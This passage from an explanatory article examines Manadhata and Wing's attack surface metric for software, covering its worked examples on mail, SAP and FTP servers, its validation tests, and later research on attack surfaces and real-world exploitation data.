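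The untrusted data items are all files. Each file also has a damage potential of 1 and counts once for reading and once for writing. Dividing by effort gives 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13 for Courier and 50/5 + 26/4 + 50/1 = 66.50 for Cyrus. The largest terms, 53 and 50, come from files that every account on the machine can read or write.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 417.67 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
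| Cyrus | 343.00 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Neither server has the lower score on all three dimensions, so the choice depends on which dimension matters most. Manadhata and colleagues suggest Cyrus for an administrator who worries about attackers gaining privileges on the machine or reading stored mail, and Courier for one who wants fewer open channels. The advice on methods also depends on the assumption that all methods are equally likely to contain an exploitable flaw. If Courier's methods were only half as likely as Cyrus's to contain one, Courier's risk-weighted total would be equivalent to about 209, below Cyrus's 343.

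### The trial at SAP

The mail servers are small programs, so to try the method on a larger scale, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing worked with the business software company SAP (*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, 2008). After talking with six product groups, they chose a core component of NetWeaver, the platform that SAP's business applications run on. They call the component only "the service". It opens a single socket and uses no persistent data items, so they measured only its methods.

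The service is written in Java, which required two changes. The first was to how the researchers recognized a direct entry or exit point, which could be a method that outsiders can call, one that calls another system, or one that uses Java's input and output library. Not every call to another system transfers relevant data, so the researchers used the documentation of 23 SAP code libraries to identify 126 methods that transfer such data, and checked the list with the service's developers.

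The second change was to the ratio. All of NetWeaver runs with the same privilege, so privilege could not distinguish one method from another or suggest any improvement. The researchers instead estimated damage potential from the sources of a method's data. In SAP's existing severity ratings for possible attacks on the service, attacks through a parameter (a value the caller passes to the method) averaged 5, attacks through stored data 3, and attacks through another system 1. Manadhata and colleagues write that they assigned values in proportion to these ratings, but they used 35, 18 and 1, which give parameters far more weight than the ratings do.

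Effort was 1 for a public interface and 18 for an internal one, which only other parts of NetWeaver can use. A public method with two parameters and three calls to another system therefore scores (2×35 + 3×1)/1 = 73. If SAP made the method internal, its score would fall to 73/18, or about 4.

The researchers built the calculation into Eclipse, the program SAP's developers used to write code, so that a developer could see how adding or removing a feature would change the score. They measured three successive releases of the service.

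| Release | Public entry and exit points | Internal entry and exit points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 63 | 0 | 4,649.00 |
| S2 | 67 | 0 | 4,687.00 |
| S3 | 71 | 4 | 5,298.44 |

S2 added new features but kept all of S1's methods so that customers' existing software would still work. It therefore meets the first theorem's requirement on methods, and its score is 0.8% higher than S1's.

In S3, the developers made one public interface internal for security reasons, which alone would have lowered the score. But they also added features, and the score rose by 13%. Because some methods became harder to reach while others were new, neither theorem ranks S3 against S2, and the conclusion that S3 is riskier depends on the chosen numbers. Manadhata and colleagues still considered the internal interfaces a good design decision, because the score would have risen further if all the interfaces had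 been public.

SAP's developers could see from the tool's output which methods contributed most to the score, but not whether 5,298.44 was high or low for software with the same functions, or how far they could lower it without removing features customers needed. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing advised developers to test a system more heavily when its score is high in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, a shorter account published in 2009. Following feedback from SAP's developers, they also planned a way to estimate the lowest and highest possible scores for a given set of functions, so that developers could tell whether a score was high.

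## How was the metric tested, and what have later studies found?

Manadhata and Wing needed evidence that their method measures exposure properly, by counting the right resources and weighting them by the right attributes. They also needed evidence that the score predicts risk, meaning that attackers will do more damage to a system with a higher score than to a similar system with a lower one. Nearly all their own tests concern how well the method measures exposure. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that they had validated the steps of the method but no specific result, and left a comparison with real attacks for later.

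### Microsoft's security bulletins

The researchers read 110 bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Each bulletin explains how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability and rates its severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Many bulletins covered several vulnerabilities, and Microsoft often rated the same vulnerability differently across versions of Windows, so the 110 bulletins produced 202 observations.

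All 202 observations mention a method, 170 (84%) mention a channel and 108 (53%) mention a data item. Manadhata and colleagues concluded that these are the right three dimensions. The figures for channels and data items show that attackers need them often enough to justify counting them. The 100% for methods is weaker evidence, because a bulletin describes a flaw in some piece of code, and the researchers recorded that code as the method. They also looked only for these three kinds of resource, so they could not have found a fourth.

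Next they used ordered logistic regression, which handles outcomes in ranked categories, to test whether the attributes in the damage potential-effort ratio were associated with severity. For methods, the coefficients were 0.948 for privilege and −0.584 for access rights. Each extra point of privilege therefore multiplied the odds of a higher severity rating by about 2.6, and each extra point of access rights reduced those odds by about 44%. Stricter access rights were also associated with lower severity for channels (−0.312) and data items (−0.310).

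These directions match those assumed in the ratio. But Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of an attack and the difficulty of carrying it out, which is close to what Manadhata and Wing mean by damage potential and effort. The regression therefore shows that privilege and access rights agree with Microsoft's judgment of severity. It includes no data on how often attackers used each vulnerability, so it does not test whether the ratio predicts attacks.

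The evidence for the other two attributes, a channel's protocol and a data item's type, is thinner. Email and TCP connections had a significant relationship with severity and named pipes did not, but the researchers had no ranking of protocols to check this against. All 108 data items were files, so the researchers could not compare types. They tested five file formats instead and found a significant relationship for three. However, their method distinguishes files from Registry entries, not one file format from another.

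### Twenty administrators

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email to find out whether the ratio indicates which resources attackers are likely to use. Fifteen worked at universities, four at companies and one at a government agency. The administrators rated their agreement with each assumption on a five-point scale and explained their answers.

Of the 20 respondents, 95% accepted methods as a dimension of the attack surface, 95% accepted channels and 85% accepted data. 90% agreed that privilege indicates damage potential, and between 70% and 85%, depending on the kind of resource, agreed that access rights indicate effort. Fourteen (70%) accepted the ratio of damage potential to effort as a sign of likely attack, four (20%) rejected it and two were neutral.

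The results for protocol and data type were inconclusive. For protocol, 45% agreed that it indicates damage potential, 25% disagreed and 30% were neutral. For data type, 45% agreed, but the report's table lists 5% as disagreeing and 50% as neutral, while its text describes a majority as disagreeing. The published p-value of 0.8252 fits 50% disagreeing and 5% neutral, so those two figures are probably swapped in the table.

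The dissenters argued that the damage an attacker can do through a channel or data item depends on the method that processes the incoming data. They considered a TCP socket as attractive to an attacker as an RPC endpoint, and a file as attractive as a cookie. The researchers responded that analysts could perhaps give every channel and data item a damage potential of 1, as they had done for the mail servers. Analysts would then avoid a difficult ranking, but a channel's score would depend only on who can connect to it, and a socket leading to code that runs as root would count the same as one leading to harmless code. Howard's count had a similar gap because it ignored which service used which socket.

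Twenty survey responses can show that the assumptions seem sensible to people who run servers. But the respondents judged each assumption separately and were not asked whether the metric's scores rank real systems correctly.

### Two FTP servers

Analysts who agree that root is more dangerous than an ordinary account can disagree about how much more. Manadhata and colleagues tested how much these judgments affect the result by measuring ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, two programs for transferring files to and from a server. Their counts total 107 direct entry and exit points for ProFTPD and 119 for Wu-FTPD. Some of ProFTPD's code runs under a special account, proftpd, which ranks between an ordinary user and root because it can open every file on the server.

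The researchers kept the ranking of privileges and access rights fixed and changed only the distance between levels. The lowest privilege always had the value 3 and the lowest access right the value 1. Each higher level added the same amount, which they varied from 1 to 20.

| | Privilege step 2, access step 17 | Privilege step 17, access step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: ordinary user | 3 | 3 |
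| Privilege: proftpd | 5 | 20 |
| Privilege: root | 7 | 37 |
| Access: no personal login needed | 1 | 1 |
| Access: logged in | 18 | 7 |
| Access: root | 35 | 13 |
| **ProFTPD score** | **349.7** | **1785.3** |
| **Wu-FTPD score** | **444.6** | **1672.1** |

The order reverses mainly because of the proftpd account. ProFTPD has 29 entry and exit points that run under this account and need no personal login, and their contribution rises from 29×5 = 145 to 29×20 = 580. Wu-FTPD has 55 such points that run as an ordinary user, and they contribute 55×3 = 165 in both cases.

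Whatever the access step, Wu-FTPD scores higher when the privilege step is 1 or 2, and ProFTPD scores higher when it is 15 or more. Between those values, the result depends on the access step. Manadhata and colleagues advised analysts to choose a medium step for privilege and a medium or high one for access rights, so that both attributes influence the result. For these two servers, a medium privilege step falls in the range where the exact numbers chosen determine which server scores higher.

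The researchers' main FTP measurement did not follow the advice either. It used a privilege step of 1 and ranked ProFTPD as more secure than Wu-FTPD on methods. To support this ranking, they cited ProFTPD's website, which said that developers who had worked on Wu-FTPD designed the new server from scratch to be secure. This is weak evidence that ProFTPD was more secure, because it is the project's own description of its goals.

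The result was steadier for the mail servers. Courier scored higher than Cyrus on methods for almost every combination of steps because it has far more entry and exit points. The choice of numbers therefore matters most when two products have similar counts of these points.

### Patches and worms

In their 2011 paper, Manadhata and Wing added a test based on vulnerability patches, which they expected to lower the score. Of the patches they considered relevant, 8 of 12 for the Firefox web browser and 7 of 10 for ProFTPD lowered it.

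Manadhata and Wing counted a patch as relevant only if they expected that type of patch to affect the score, which excluded 36 of the 48 Firefox patches and 11 of the 21 ProFTPD patches. The 15 patches that lowered the score make up 22% of all 69. Excluding some patches was reasonable, because a patch that adds a missing length check does not change a function's privilege or access rights, and Manadhata and Wing never said that their score reflects the number of flaws. But patches are then a poor test of whether the score predicts risk, because a security patch normally makes a product safer, and they expected about two-thirds of these patches to have no effect on the score.

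The 2007 report also cited two worms as anecdotal evidence. Sasser exploited a buffer overflow in an RPC interface that anyone could reach on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, which Sasser did not affect. A similar restriction protected Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 from the Zotob worm.

Both cases support the practice of reducing exposure but don't test the formula, and the researchers chose them as successes without counting the attacks that got through anyway. On the scale used for the mail servers, restricting access to one root method from anyone to administrators would lower its contribution from 5/1 to 5/4, a drop of 3.75 points, or less than 1% of Courier's total for methods. A change that stops a worm could therefore lower the score only slightly.

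### A popular phrase and a less popular calculation

Other researchers adopted the term "attack surface" more readily than the metric. In *Attack Surface Definitions* (2018), Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues reviewed 644 papers that used the phrase, collected up to mid-2016. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. The most cited definition, with 43 citations, came from Manadhata and Wing's 2011 paper. Only 41 papers discussed attack surfaces at the level of program files, source files or functions, where an analyst would apply the metric.

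The reviewers sorted the definitions that others had cited into six groups, some of which are incompatible with each other. In one group, the attack surface is the set of vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a program without flaws has no attack surface. Howard, however, wanted to measure exposure because doing so would not depend on knowing the flaws.

Manadhata and Wing's method requires source code, which software testers often cannot access. Heumann, Keller and Türpe's 2010 adaptation for websites, *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, therefore returned to a weighted list of features that a tester can observe or estimate from a browser. The list has 22 components, including file uploads, cookies, scripts loaded from other sites and the user's access rights. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared components, with a maximum of about 60.8.

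Heumann and colleagues set the weights by estimating each feature's importance themselves, and wrote that future versions should use empirically validated weights. They checked the scores against their expectation that large, complicated sites would score higher and that similar applications would score alike. The music site last.fm scored 35.74 and the much simpler gaos.org 14.63, while two applications called BSCW and cFolders both scored 16.98. The metric squares each component's value before adding them, which gives large components a great deal of influence. Last.fm's cookies have a value of 25, so they contribute 625 of the 1,277 points under the square root, or about half. The scores' agreement with the designers' expectations can't show whether cookies deserve that much weight, because that depends on their role in attacks.

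In the 2022 paper *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli examined what earlier lists and definitions of the attack surface leave out. They spent a year reviewing 810 vulnerability reports from 2016 to 2020 and 634 entries in a public catalog of software weaknesses. They labeled where each attack entered, what it targeted and which mechanism made it possible. They identified 279 concepts, only 25 of which they found in earlier work. Earlier work covered 8 of the 119 concepts at the source code level.

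The additions include functions that convert numbers from one type to another, and deserialization, in which a program rebuilds an object from stored or transmitted data. They are useful to someone reviewing code. Manadhata and Wing's definition covers any function that receives outside data, directly or through other functions, whether or not they name that type of function, so the 6.7% does not mean that their method misses 93% of the attack surface. The omission is more serious in practice, because they had no tool for tracing data to the indirect entry points where many of these operations take place. Moshtari and colleagues offer no weights or totals, so an analyst can use their catalog to look for openings but not to check whether a score is right.

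### Where the known vulnerabilities are

In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues from North Carolina State University and Microsoft found a way to include indirect entry points without tracing data through the code. When a program crashes, the system can record a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running and which called which. If a user's activity led to the crash, users can reach the functions in the trace. The team collected traces from Windows 8, removed those from crashes due to hardware, and treated everything that appeared in the rest as part of the attack surface.

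The traces covered 48.4% of the system's binaries (its compiled program files), and these contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Compared with a survey, this is much better evidence that flaws are concentrated in code that outsiders can reach. But heavily used code crashes more often and probably also gets more attention from people looking for flaws, so some of the overlap may reflect where they looked. Theisen and colleagues warned that relying on known vulnerabilities could bias the result, and they studied only one system.

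They also tried using the attack surface to improve a statistical model that predicts which binaries contain vulnerabilities. Restricting the model to binaries that appeared in the traces raised the share of vulnerable binaries it found only from 7% to 10%. Half of its warnings were correct both before and after the restriction.

Nuthan Munaiah and Andrew Meneely approached the same question with call graphs, measuring how many steps separate a function from the nearest entry point, exit point or dangerous system call. The 2018 review, which they co-wrote, reports that they found vulnerabilities tend to lie near the attack surface. Like the stack-trace study, this finding supports looking at entry points. Neither study tests the damage potential-effort ratio, because the researchers located vulnerabilities and did not compare the total scores of different systems.

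### Attacks on real machines

A direct test of the score would compare it with attacks on machines in use. In 2014, Nayak, Marino and colleagues wrote in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated attack surfaces in the field. They had suitable data on attacks, nearly 300 million reports from Symantec security software on 6.3 million computers over four years. But they did not calculate Howard's score or Manadhata and Wing's, so their study doesn't show whether either one predicts attacks. It does show how attacks are distributed, which any such prediction would have to match.

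The team defined the "exercised attack surface" of a computer as the number of different vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on it in a given month. The reports record attempts the software blocked but do not show whether the owner had already installed a patch. They also come only from Symantec customers, who may be more careful than other people.

Attackers exploited about 15% of the known vulnerabilities across Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, and no more than 35% in any one product. Products with similar numbers of exploited vulnerabilities could also be attacked at very different rates. Internet Explorer 8 and Adobe Reader 9 each had 29 exploited vulnerabilities, but attackers targeted them on 0.04% of machines with Internet Explorer 8 and 24.2% of machines with Reader 9.

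Some of the changes between versions fit the theory. The exercised attack surface of Adobe Reader fell about a thousandfold from version 9 to version 10, which introduced a sandbox to limit what malicious code can do after it gets in. In *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, a summary by one of the team, Dumitraș (2014) notes that Internet Explorer 7 also introduced a sandbox and dropped several old features to reduce its attack surface. The share of machines on which attackers targeted the browser fell from 3.5% for version 6 to 0.2% for version 7.

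Manadhata and Wing's metric would count a sandbox as lower privilege and a dropped feature as fewer methods, so both should lower the score. Because the two changes arrived together, the data cannot show how much each contributed. Dumitraș makes the same point about security mechanisms in general.

Nayak and colleagues also found that six of the ten operating-system vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most were in components that owners could disable if they did not need them. They estimated that disabling those components would have prevented 67.3% of the attacks on the ten vulnerabilities, excluding attacks on the one that the Conficker worm exploited.

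Conficker's vulnerability was in a component that owners could not turn off and accounted for 17.9 million of the 18.1 million attacks. With Conficker included, disabling the six components would have prevented less than 1% of attacks. Counting attacks exaggerates the difference, since the worm repeatedly struck the same machines. It reached 66,408 machines, about three times as many as the vulnerability with the next-widest reach. Even so, that component would have been one among many in a metric that adds up openings.
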